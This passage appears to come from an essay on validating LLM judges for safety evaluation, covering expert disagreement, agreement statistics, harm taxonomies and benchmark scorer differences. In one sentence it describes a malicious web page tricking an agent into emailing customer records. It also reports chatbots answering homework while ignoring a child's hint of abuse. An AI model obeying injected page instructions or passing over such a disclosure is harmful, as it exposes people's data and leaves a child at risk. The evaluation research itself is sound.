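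The gap between the judge's scores and the experts' varied, so it does not cancel out in a comparison of two models, as a constant offset would. On defence, the judge scored 17 points above the experts on transcripts it labelled safe and 40 points above them on those it labelled unsafe. This narrows the gap between strong and weak defences, so even the difference between two models' scores can't be relied on as it stands.

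The scores are a better basis for ranking models on defence than on harm. Defence scores ranged from 60.2 to 99.6 across the models, and the ranking hardly changed when five other LLM judges scored a sample of the transcripts. Harm scores spanned only 8.6 points. GPT-4o-mini also scored responses from GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, compared with 1.4 to 2.6 points for other model families. A difference of that size could easily reorder models with such close scores, and a rank correlation across 50 individual responses would not reveal it.

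A judge with a similar offset can be much worse at ordering answers. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small judges with nine human raters on 300 answers. LLaMA-3-8B scored 23.0 points too high, almost the same offset as the *FUSE* judge on defence, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 9.5 points too high, with a correlation of 0.340. The human raters agreed very closely with one another, so they are an unlikely source of the mismatch.

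### What averaging hides

Evaluators usually publish one score per model, averaged over many responses. Agreement on these averages can be much higher than agreement on individual responses. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 crowdworkers and three LLM judges rated 300 responses from 25 models on five traits. For individual responses, the correlation between human and judge ratings ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness (how cautious a model is). Averaging the same ratings for each model raised the correlations to 0.38 for deference and 0.78 for guardedness.

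Averaging should have this effect on random errors. Suppose real differences between models account for a fifth of the variation in each rater's scores, and the rest is independent noise. The correlation between two raters on individual answers will be 0.2. If each model's score is an average over 12 answers, about the number per model in this study, the correlation rises to 0.75. The noise largely cancels out, although neither rater has become any better at judging an answer.

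A higher correlation between averages can therefore be a real improvement for someone comparing models. But averaging removes only errors that differ from answer to answer. If a judge consistently overrates one model's style, the error remains in that model's average, however many answers are averaged.

The study has limits as a test of judges. The crowdworkers were not experts and often disagreed with one another, which accounts for some of the low correlations on single responses. Contreras also chose the 300 responses to cover a wide range of judge scores, which tends to raise correlations. With only 25 models, the 0.38 correlation for deference could be due to chance.

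### Which statistic suits which use?

**Ranking models.** A scorer used for ranking has to preserve the differences between models. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, work out what this requires when labels are yes or no. If a share *x* of a model's answers is truly harmful, the scorer will on average report a rate of

*y* = TPR × *x* + FPR × (1 − *x*)

where TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. A true difference between two models therefore appears multiplied by TPR − FPR, a quantity called Youden's J. It is 0.56 for scorer A, 0.91 for B and 0.20 for C. If a second chatbot's true harm rate were 5%, five points below the first, A would report a difference of 2.8 points, B 4.6 and C 1.0. Balanced accuracy is the same information on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated as (J + 1) / 2.

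Collot and colleagues give a real example of 1,000 labelled responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the other responses. A more cautious judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. Raw agreement and kappa are both higher for the cautious judge, with kappa working out at 0.42 against 0.38. But J is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the cautious one, so the first would show differences between models more clearly. It would also overstate the violation rate more, reporting 19.6% compared with the cautious judge's 11.6%.

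J is a better guide to ranking than kappa, but it measures only the size of the reported difference and ignores how much that difference varies from sample to sample. Scorer C's low rates vary less than B's. The expected difference between the two chatbots would reach the usual threshold of statistical significance with about 1,130 answers from each chatbot using C, and about 490 using B. C's disadvantage is therefore much smaller than one would expect from the two J values.

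J also assumes that the scorer has the same error rates for every model, as Collot and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the experts' labels as correct. For numerical scores, the closest equivalent is the rank correlation between model averages, together with a check that the scorer does not favour particular models.

When a scorer is used to estimate a rate, it is useful to compare its rate with the experts' rate on a random sample and to report its two error rates separately. A matching rate is not enough, because scorer A's overall rate is right only when about 10% of answers are harmful. With the same error rates, it would report 7.2% for a chatbot whose true rate was 5%, and 15.6% for one whose true rate was 20%. Researchers who know both error rates can also correct a reported rate, provided those error rates still hold for the new answers.

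Measuring the error rates takes more labels than measuring agreement, because a random sample may contain few harmful answers. If the sample contained 20 harmful answers and a scorer flagged 12 of them, the 95% interval for its true-positive rate would run from about 39% to 78%.

Someone acting on an individual label needs to know how often a flag is right and how often a cleared answer is harmful. About 60% of scorer A's flags are right, compared with 56% of B's and all of C's. Of the answers each scorer clears, 4.4% of A's, none of B's and 8.2% of C's are harmful. A company that wants to stop every harmful answer for human review should choose B. One that suspends a user's account whenever the scorer flags something might reasonably prefer C, which has the lowest kappa of the three. These percentages change with the true harm rate, so they need checking on the kind of answers the scorer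 will handle.

An overall figure can also hide low agreement in some categories, as it did with flattery in *Eudaimonia*. In the psychosis study, three judges' kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall. On individual criteria, such as whether a reply validates a delusion or fails to refer the user for help, they ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A clinician who relies on one criterion needs the figure for that criterion.

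The gap between numerical scores can also help identify doubtful cases. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, compared its judge's scores with human preferences on pairs of figures. When the two scores were less than two points apart, the judge matched the human preference, where there was one, 46.7% of the time, which is close to chance. When they were more than ten points apart, it did so 87.0% of the time. The researchers therefore treat gaps of less than two points as ties.

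## Do the experts agree with one another, and can they be wrong?

Every statistic in the previous section treats the experts' labels as correct. That is safe only if qualified people would agree on an answer's label and that label is right.

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) tested whether psychiatrists agree about chatbot answers on mental health. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 answers from four AI models. Three certified psychiatrists rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They had practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes and did not know which model had written each answer.

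The psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another on all eight factors. The intraclass correlation for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and anything below 0.40 is poor by a widely used guideline. They differed most over answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, and least over answers about ADHD.

These coefficients may make the disagreement look larger than it was. On average, a rating was only about half a point from the mean of the three. If the four models gave answers of similar quality, the psychiatrists had little real difference to detect, and the intraclass correlation would be low even if their ratings were fairly close.

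### What the psychiatrists disagreed about

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist about how they had judged the answers. Psychiatrist A first considered whether an answer could hurt someone, and generally passed answers that could not. Psychiatrist B looked for empathy and practical next steps, because a user who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and not try again. Psychiatrist C stressed that an answer suited to one cultural community may be wrong for another.

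The clearest disagreement was over "boundaries", meaning how well an answer makes the chatbot's limits clear. C gave a high rating only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few answers did, and C rated 332 of the 360 answers 2. A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, and gave ratings of 3, 4 and 5.

On this factor Krippendorff's alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues describe as structured disagreement worse than chance. But alpha can be negative even when raters don't rank answers in opposite orders. If one rater gave every answer a 4 and another gave every answer a 2, alpha would be close to −1, although they never disagreed about which answer was better. The psychiatrists' disagreement over boundaries seems to be mostly of this kind, a difference in how much they demanded of any answer.

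Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy and that more training would not remove the disagreement. Their evidence is good for boundaries, where C's stated rule explains C's ratings, but weaker elsewhere. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how many ratings would have changed on another day. People who explain their ratings afterwards may also make them sound more systematic than they were.

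The harm ratings are especially hard to interpret because the paper describes their scale in two ways. It defines 1 as the worst rating and 5 as the best on every factor, but later treats a higher harm rating as more harm. C's average severity rating of 4.73 could therefore mean that C thought the answers were nearly harmless or very dangerous. The paper uses the second reading as evidence that C's views are consistent. If the psychiatrists read the scale differently from one another, some of their disagreement about harm came from confusion about the scale, not from differences in philosophy.

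### What an average of expert labels means

Suppose an answer refers the user to a professional but does not mention that it comes from an AI. Psychiatrist A gives it 4 for boundaries and psychiatrist C gives it 2, so the average is 3. An answer that both find mediocre also gets 3. An LLM judge that scores both answers 3 matches the reference labels perfectly, although neither psychiatrist would accept its score for the first answer. If the panel instead decided by majority vote whether the first answer was "adequate" or "inadequate", the label would depend on whether the third member agreed with A or C.

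Averaging works well against random error. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over *k* raters from the reliability of one rater, *R*<sub>1</sub>:

*R*<sub>k</sub> = *k* *R*<sub>1</sub> / (1 + (*k* − 1) *R*<sub>1</sub>)

With all eight factors pooled, reliability was 0.27 for one psychiatrist and 0.53 for the three-person average. By the formula, a panel of 30 similar psychiatrists would reach 0.92. That average would be stable, but it would still mix several standards, weighted by how many psychiatrists hold each one. Jafari and colleagues call this averaging a policy choice that researchers mistake for a neutral calculation. They recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start and keeping labels from different approaches separate.

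An average of expert ratings can be useful even when individual experts agree little. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts rated 18 simulated counselling sessions in Japanese. On four of five measures, including empathy and overall quality, a single expert's reliability was only 0.20 to 0.26. However, each session had about nine ratings, and averaging nine ratings raises the estimated reliability to between 0.69 and 0.76.

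The fifth measure was "softening sustain talk", the skill of responding well when a client argues against changing. A single expert's reliability on it was 0.03, and averaging nine ratings would raise that only to about 0.22. The simulated clients were compliant and rarely argued, so the experts had little to judge, and adding more experts would not have helped much.

### When more than one label is reasonable

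Sometimes a single rater can see a case for two labels. A comment may be toxic if sincere but harmless if meant as a joke, and the rubric may not specify which reading to use. Most checks still make the rater pick one label, a method called forced choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice with asking raters to mark every label that could reasonably apply.

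The two methods can rank judges in opposite orders. In the following made-up example, 100 people label one comment, and two judges each label it 100 times.

| | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only "toxic" reasonable | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Finds both labels reasonable | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Finds only "not toxic" reasonable | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Says "toxic" under forced choice | 20 | 50 | 20 |
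| Marks "toxic" when free to mark both | 50 | 50 | 20 |

Judge X interprets the comment exactly as the people do, while Judge Y never identifies the toxic reading. When forced to choose one label, the people who see both readings pick "not toxic" and Judge X picks "toxic". Forced choice therefore makes Y look perfect and X look 30 points too harsh. When everyone can mark both labels, X matches the people and Y misses the 30 who see a case for "toxic".

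Researchers cannot detect the difference from forced-choice labels, however many they collect. The 20 people who said "toxic" might belong to a group in which nobody had doubts or to one in which 30 people did. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, under their model of how raters choose, researchers can recover the full set of labels that raters find reasonable from forced choices only if the instructions specify what to do when several labels fit.

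They then tested judges on 11 rating tasks, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. In one example with eight judges labelling toxic comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first on forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small came seventh. When the researchers compared the judges with the full sets of reasonable labels, Mistral Small came first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. In the published version, with nine judges, choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement reduced performance by up to 31%.

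The size of that loss depends on how many people would have accepted a second label, which has to be assumed because the existing datasets recorded only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues estimated this share for the judges, by asking them both for a single label and for every label they would accept, and then tried a range of similar values for people. In the table, 80 people chose "not toxic" and 30 of them would also have accepted "toxic", a share of 0.375. When the researchers set the share below about 0.2 to 0.3, the judges selected using the best forced-choice statistic, which compares the whole spread of labels rather than only the majority label, were nearly as good. The toxicity example therefore shows that a reversal can happen, but how often it happens with real raters is still unknown.

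Researchers can fix this with little effort by adding "maybe" to the rubric, with an instruction to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If forced-choice labels already exist, researchers can ask raters to label a small sample both with and without the "maybe" option. In the experiments, 100 such pairs of ratings were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

The psychiatrists' rubric, though, needed a rule on whether a chatbot must say that it is an AI. A "maybe" option would not have helped, because C was sure what an answer had to contain. With a rule on disclosure, A and C would probably have agreed on most labels while still disagreeing about whether the rule was good.

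### Two consistent panels that measure different things

High agreement within a panel can be misleading. Narayanan compared two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries in the SummEval dataset, which 16 automated systems had produced from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, score the same summaries, and correlated its scores with each panel's average.

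| Correlation between | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and experts | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Judge and crowdworkers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| One expert and the other experts | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| One crowdworker and the other crowdworkers | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The judge would look fairly good to a researcher who had only the expert panel and useless to one who had only the crowdworkers. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the difference. Narayanan also tried smaller versions of the same model. Average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest version to 0.55 for the largest, which is 64 times as large, while correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.053.

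To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan used a statistic called eta squared, written η². It is the share of the variation in ratings that a grouping accounts for:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

If raters think some systems write better summaries than others, grouping the ratings by system will produce groups with different averages and a large η². Grouping by article works the same way and picks up anything the 16 summaries of one article share, such as a difficult subject. Even random groups differ slightly, so Narayanan shuffled the ratings 2,000 times to see how large η² would be by chance.

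| Share of variation explained | By system | By article |
|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |
| Judge | 0.32–0.45 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Experts | 0.18–0.34 | 0.05–0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.006–0.012 | 0.11–0.16 |

Unlike the experts and the judge, the crowdworkers did not distinguish between systems, so their ratings are no use for ranking systems, which is the purpose of the dataset. Their ratings did vary with the article, but system and article together account for at most 17% of the variation in the crowdworkers' average ratings, while more than 80% of that variation is consistent between crowdworkers. Most of what they agreed about must therefore have been specific to individual summaries, and neither the experts nor the judge detected it.

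Narayanan does not identify what it was. Neither length nor a general impression of quality that spilled over into all four ratings explains it. Another possibility is that the dataset paired the crowdworkers' ratings with the wrong summaries of the right articles, which would produce much the same results. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and SummEval also reports almost no correlation between the panels, so the fault would have to be in the original data. But one of Narayanan's checks on the data was to reproduce the published agreement within each panel, and such a mix-up would leave that agreement unchanged. Under either explanation, no one could have told from the crowdworkers' consistency that their ratings could not rank the systems.

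The comparison also covers only one dataset, one family of judges and one wording of the judge's instructions. The experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, while the crowdworkers rated once, alone. Krippendorff's alpha for the experts was 0.41 in the first round, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second, so some of the experts' agreement came from seeing each other's scores. The paper shows that the panels are not interchangeable, but not that either is right. The experts' ratings are the better basis for ranking systems because they at least differ between systems, but those differences could reflect something other than quality.

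Few datasets would allow anyone to repeat the test. Narayanan examined 13 that researchers use to check judges and found only SummEval suitable for comparing panels summary by summary. Several of the others merge their raters into a single label or do not record who gave which rating, which hides any disagreement between groups of raters. But Narayanan cites an earlier study of machine translation in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked the systems very differently, so the SummEval result is unlikely to be unique to that dataset.

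### The ceiling that rater noise sets

Noise in the human ratings limits how well any scorer can match them. Suppose a panel's average rating for each item is the sum of two parts: a consistent part *T*, which the same kind of raters would give again, and a random part that would differ next time. The panel's reliability, *R*<sub>k</sub>, is the share of the variation that comes from *T*. A scorer that reproduced *T* exactly would still not match the random part, so its correlation with the panel's average would be

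highest possible correlation = √*R*<sub>k</sub>

The average of the three SummEval experts' coherence ratings had a reliability of 0.79, so the ceiling on a scorer's correlation with that average was 0.89. Researchers often divide a scorer's correlation by the ceiling to estimate what the correlation would be without rater noise. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.57 by 0.89 gives 0.64.

This ceiling is higher than the "human ceiling" in most published checks, which is the agreement between one rater and another. Two SummEval experts correlated at about 0.56 on coherence, with noise in both sets of ratings. A perfect scorer would add no noise of its own, so it would correlate at √0.56, or 0.75, with one expert and at 0.89 with the average of three. A scorer can therefore exceed the agreement between humans without being better than they are at the task, and one that equals it may still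 have a lot of room to improve.

The usual human ceiling also drops when experts disagree more, so it is easier to reach. If the psychiatrists had been the reference for a judge of boundaries, the judge would have needed to agree with them only slightly to match their agreement with one another.

Correcting for noise cannot show that a panel measures the right thing. *T* is whatever the raters consistently respond to, whether or not that is coherence, harm or fraud. If every fraud specialist mistook a certain kind of satire for a scam, the mistake would be part of *T* and raise the panel's reliability. In SummEval, the crowdworkers' average was even more reliable than the experts' on coherence, at 0.83, which gives a ceiling of 0.91. Dividing the judge's correlation of 0.03 by that ceiling still gives 0.03. The correction treats both panels as sound targets and attributes all the remaining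 disagreement to the judge.

### Judges that are more lenient than a strict clinician

LLM judges have agreed less often with specialists than with the general public. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked dietitians and clinical psychologists to choose the better of two chatbot answers in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with LLM judges 68% of the time and the psychologists 64%, when guessing would give about 50%.

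Much newer judges still disagree with specialists. In *Distinct Profiles*, four judges released in 2026, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rated the overall quality of the counselling 1.2 to 1.9 points above the experts' average on a five-point scale. In their explanations, the judges often credited a respectful tone and quick progress towards a plan, while the experts criticised shallow responses to the client's emotions. Random errors in the experts' ratings can't explain a gap like this, because they go both ways and mostly cancel out.

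Whether an LLM judge counts as too lenient can depend on which expert it is compared with. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took health conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe chatbot should notice that information is missing, and ask for it or qualify its answer. Four LLM judges and two independent clinicians, who did not know which model had written each answer, then decided whether each of 50 answers had done so.

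The stricter clinician passed 52% of the answers and the more lenient one passed 70%. They gave the same verdict on 74%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47.

| Judge | Answers passed | Compared with the stricter clinician | Compared with the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
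| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician by more than chance would explain, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. Even when all four judges passed an answer, the clinicians did not always agree with them. The stricter clinician passed 74% of these 31 answers, and the more lenient one passed 84%.

An automated grader can reach the human ceiling on agreement and still produce a different pass rate from an expert's. Grok's kappa was 0.55 with the stricter clinician and 0.45 with the other, about the same as the clinicians' 0.47 with each other. A developer would report a pass rate of 66% using Grok and 52% using the stricter clinician, even though Grok could replace either clinician by the usual standard.

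Afrasyab, a physician, also labelled the answers and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47 of the 50, but Afrasyab designed the test, so this is not an independent third opinion. Some of the test items were also flawed. By Afrasyab's own count, 14 of the 33 different messages could still be answered after the deletion, and seven were writing or administrative tasks, for which caution about missing information is not the right standard. These flaws don't explain why the clinicians differed. On the 28 answers to clinical questions that really did lack information, the stricter clinician passed 46% and the more lenient one 68%, a slightly wider gap than before. With only 50 answers and two clinicians, the study can't show which of them is closer to good medical practice. That would require knowing what happened to patients who received each kind of answer.

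### When the experts are wrong

In some fields people can check the experts' answers directly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A program compares each model's final answer, but not its reasoning, with a physicist's answer, which serves as the reference label. If the physicist's answer is wrong, the program will mark a correct answer as wrong.

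Such errors matter more as models improve. Suppose that three of 50 reference answers are wrong and a model solves 49 problems correctly, including those three. It will appear to have made four mistakes, but three of them will be the experts'. A model that matched all 50 reference answers, including the wrong ones, would score 100%. If a model failed half the problems, the same three faulty answers would hardly affect the result. Some physics benchmarks seem to have reached the stage where these errors matter. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts regrade the answers, and reports that leading benchmarks were partly broken and that scores on them were close to the maximum.

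Physicists can settle such cases by redoing the calculation. Once someone points out a wrong sign or a missing term, others can confirm it without relying on that person's reputation. The psychiatrists had no comparable check. One told Jafari and colleagues, "There's no blood test for a good response."

Experts on harm can still be wrong, but their mistakes are harder to detect. Some of their judgments can be checked against outcomes, and these sometimes prove inaccurate. Jafari and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies in which clinicians predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. An automated judge trained to copy those predictions could agree with clinicians almost perfectly and be nearly as poor at identifying who was in danger.

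A mismatch between a scorer and an expert is therefore only a reason to look more closely. The fraud company had ten mismatches in its sample of 200 answers. In some, the judge may have missed a scam, and in others a specialist may have misread the answer. The rubric may also allow both labels, or the specialist may be applying a stricter standard than colleagues would. These problems need different remedies, but each mismatch lowers the agreement figure by the same amount, whatever its cause.

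The 190 matches need checking too. If the company reviews only the mismatches and corrects the specialists where they were wrong, the judge's agreement can only go up, because nobody has looked for answers that the judge and the specialists both got wrong. The same applies when researchers recheck only the answers marked wrong on a physics test. A fairer review would mix the mismatches with a random sample of matches and hide both original labels from the reviewer.

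## Do harm categories with the same name measure the same thing?

Two expert panels may use the same name for a harm but define it differently. Two scorers can then each agree closely with their own panel but rate different chatbots as safer.

Egal and Taskin (2026), in *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, collected 174 category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policies. Three of their entries for privacy differ in what they classify:

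- Llama Guard, Meta's program for flagging unsafe content, covers responses that contain sensitive, non-public personal information. This is about what the model says.
- Anthropic's usage policy forbids using its models to compromise people's privacy. This is about what the user intends.
- SproutBench, a test of chatbots for young people, covers the risk that children will share sensitive data without meaning to. This is about what happens to the user.

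Each of the following made-up cases counts as a privacy problem under only one of them.

| | Llama Guard | Anthropic's policy | SproutBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for a plumber, and the chatbot gives out a stranger's unlisted number | Yes | No | No |
| A user asks how to track down an ex-partner who is hiding, and the chatbot refuses | No | Yes | No |
| A child tells the chatbot her full name, school and address | No | No | Yes |

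Definitions can differ even when they have a common source. MLCommons, an industry group, publishes a list of 12 hazards that many developers follow, including Meta for Llama Guard. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for Arabic, follows the same list, but its privacy category covers responses that reveal personal information "without consent". A chatbot that drafts a letter to a user's doctor has to repeat the user's medical details. Taken literally, Llama Guard's definition covers that letter, but SalamahBench's does not.

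Benchmarks also classify fraud differently. SalamahBench puts it under non-violent crimes, together with theft and property damage. CAREBench, a child-safety benchmark, has a category called "Scams, Fraud & Extortion", but defines it as coercion aimed at minors. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) merges the 12 MLCommons hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. Privacy and intellectual property share one of these categories, so a model's score in the category that covers privacy could get worse because it copied song lyrics.

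Taxonomies for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, have a related problem. *AgentDoG* (2026) criticises them for mixing up where a risk comes from, how the agent fails and what harm results. If a malicious web page tricks an agent into emailing out a customer's records, one rater could file the case under malicious input and another under privacy, and both would be right. *AgentDoG* therefore labels each case separately for source, failure and harm.

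### What 174 definitions leave out

Egal and Taskin sorted the 174 definitions by what they describe. They found that 104 describe the model's output, 25 the user's intent and 15 the user's own situation. The other 30 were too vague to sort. Most of those came from WildGuard and Safe-Child-LLM, two frameworks for which Egal and Taskin found only category names. Anyone labelling answers from the names alone has to decide what each category means.

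Of the 15 categories about the user's situation, ten concern harm from the AI system itself, such as emotional dependence. Two concern personal information, one concerns self-harm, and two do not specify a source. None of the 174 categories covers a child who tells a chatbot that another person is hurting them. Child abuse appears in many of the taxonomies, but as something a model must not describe or help a user commit. The child-safety benchmark KORA has a category called "Domestic Harm, Neglect & Home Instability", but its definition covers content that excuses or plays down bad conditions at home.

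In August 2026, Egal and Taskin used five scripted conversations to test how six consumer chatbots handle such disclosures. In one, a child asks for help with five sentences on photosynthesis. The child then apologises for a slow reply, mentions being outside until one because "mums bf was in a mood again", and asks whether the paragraph is long enough. Five chatbots expressed brief sympathy and answered the question. The sixth, Grok, only corrected its sentence count. Guidance on interviewing children recommends asking an open question about what happened, but none of the chatbots did.

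The researchers ran five scripts once and scored the results themselves, so their test can't establish how often chatbots respond this way, but the homework replies illustrate how agreement with experts can fail to reveal a missing category. Experts who followed most of these taxonomies would probably mark those replies as safe, because the replies contain nothing prohibited. An LLM judge that matched the experts would do the same, and its scores wouldn't show that a child might be in danger.

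The counts are less certain than the gap. Egal and Taskin did all the sorting, and some of their decisions are debatable. For example, they count ShieldGemma's four categories as output, although the definitions describe what a user's prompt may contain. KORA alone supplies 26 of the 104 output categories, so the total also depends on how finely each framework divides its subject. Existing categories might catch some disclosures by accident. OpenAI's "violence" category covers depictions of physical injury, which could include a child's account of being hit. But it would flag the message as violent content, and systems usually block or refuse such messages, which is the wrong response to a child asking for help.

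### The same answers under five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured how much differences between benchmarks affect results. The scorers in their five benchmarks apply very different standards, even though all five take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies.

| Benchmark | What its scorer looks for | Judge model | Average score on its own prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | Any ethical concern | GPT-4o-mini | 0.568 |
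| HEx-PHI | Degree of compliance that violates policy, from 1 to 5 | GPT-4o-mini | 2.508 |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | Llama-3-70B | 0.201 |
| StrongREJECT | A specific, convincing answer instead of a refusal, from 0 to 1 | GPT-4o-mini | 0.211 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | Some level of answer | ChatGLM2-6B | 0.974 |

The researchers split each of the five benchmarks into its prompts and its scorer, then paired every set of prompts with every scorer, giving 25 combinations. They tested 13 open-source models: four widely used chatbots, three "abliterated" models altered to stop them refusing, and six that other developers had trained further, some for fields such as finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer, so differences between scorers on a set of prompts can't come from differences in the models' behaviour.

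ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer marked 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe. StrongREJECT's scorer marked about 45% of the same answers as unsafe, HarmEval's 35%, HEx-PHI's 29% and JailbreakBench's 12%. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave almost every model a rate near 100% on the other prompts, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons between models. Even without it, the highest rate is almost four times the lowest.

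Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which the scorers disagreed most. Many drew answers that explain something harmful without giving instructions, such as how people use surveillance cameras to obtain private information. A scorer that looks for any ethical concern may flag such an answer, while one that requires specific harmful details may not. Other prompts expressed a bad intention in the first person, such as wanting to get someone's personal details over the phone. Some scorers gave more weight to the user's intention, and others to how specific the answer was. The written definitions of privacy also differ in whether they focus on intent or output.

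Each scorer in this study combines a judge model, rubric, scale, threshold and examples, so the results do not show which part causes the disagreement. The judge model can contribute. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) compared several LLM judges on the same criteria. In the operational misuse category, Claude Haiku matched the other judges' safety labels only about 45% of the time, because it often marked as unsafe what they marked as safe.

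**Scorers compared with prompts.** Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared how much the unsafe rate varied when they changed the scorer and when they changed the prompts. The median standard deviation was 0.155 across scorers with the prompts fixed, and 0.099 across prompts with the scorer fixed. They call this difference suggestive, which seems right. Scorers mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and a split at least that favourable to scorers would occur by chance about 29% of the time. A test that also considers the size of the differences gave a borderline *p* of 0.05. The evidence that scorers matter a great deal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they matter more than prompts.

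The rates from JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets, with a standard deviation of 0.056, compared with 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to JailbreakBench's strict threshold, but part of the reason may simply be that when a scorer flags few answers, its rate has less room to vary.

Changing the benchmark affected models in the middle of the ranking most. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models in every combination the researchers compared, and two of the abliterated models (those with their refusals removed) stayed among the four least safe. One finance model moved across nine of the 13 positions, and a medical model and another finance model each moved across six. Some of this movement is expected, because a model in the middle can move up or down and often has similar scores to its neighbours. It is still a problem for someone choosing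 a model, who rarely needs a benchmark to rule out an abliterated one and is more likely to be comparing models in the middle.

Combining several automated judges does not remove the differences between their categories. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested models that could consult Wikipedia articles, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of three judges flagged it. Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and WildGuard served as the judges, each with its own set of categories. ShieldGemma has only four: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. Help with a financial scam does not clearly belong in any of them. If ShieldGemma does not flag such an answer, the answer counts as unsafe only if both other judges flag it.

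### The multitrait-multimethod test

Psychologists faced a similar problem with personality tests. Two tests of honesty might disagree because they measure different things, and a test of honesty might agree with a test of courtesy only because both use the same kind of questionnaire. To distinguish the effects of trait and method, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations.

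One of their examples is a 1934 study that measured traits such as courtesy and honesty in schoolchildren, using both ratings by classmates and a word-association test.

| Correlation between | |
|---|---|
| Courtesy and honesty, both rated by classmates | 0.74 |
| Courtesy rated by classmates and courtesy on the word test | 0.13 |
| Honesty rated by classmates and honesty on the word test | 0.12 |

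If both methods measured courtesy, their courtesy scores should correlate strongly. But classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated much more strongly with their ratings of the child's honesty than with the other method's courtesy score. The classmates may have had a general opinion of each child that influenced every rating, which psychologists call a halo effect. The ratings were still reliable (0.82 for courtesy), so a researcher who had only the ratings would not have noticed a problem.

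Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate well above zero.
2. That correlation should be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by different methods.
3. It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should be related to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used.

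Agreement between methods is called convergent validity if it meets the first requirement. The other three requirements concern discriminant validity, which means that a measure can be distinguished from measures of other things. A test needs both, because it can fail by correlating too highly with tests of something else.

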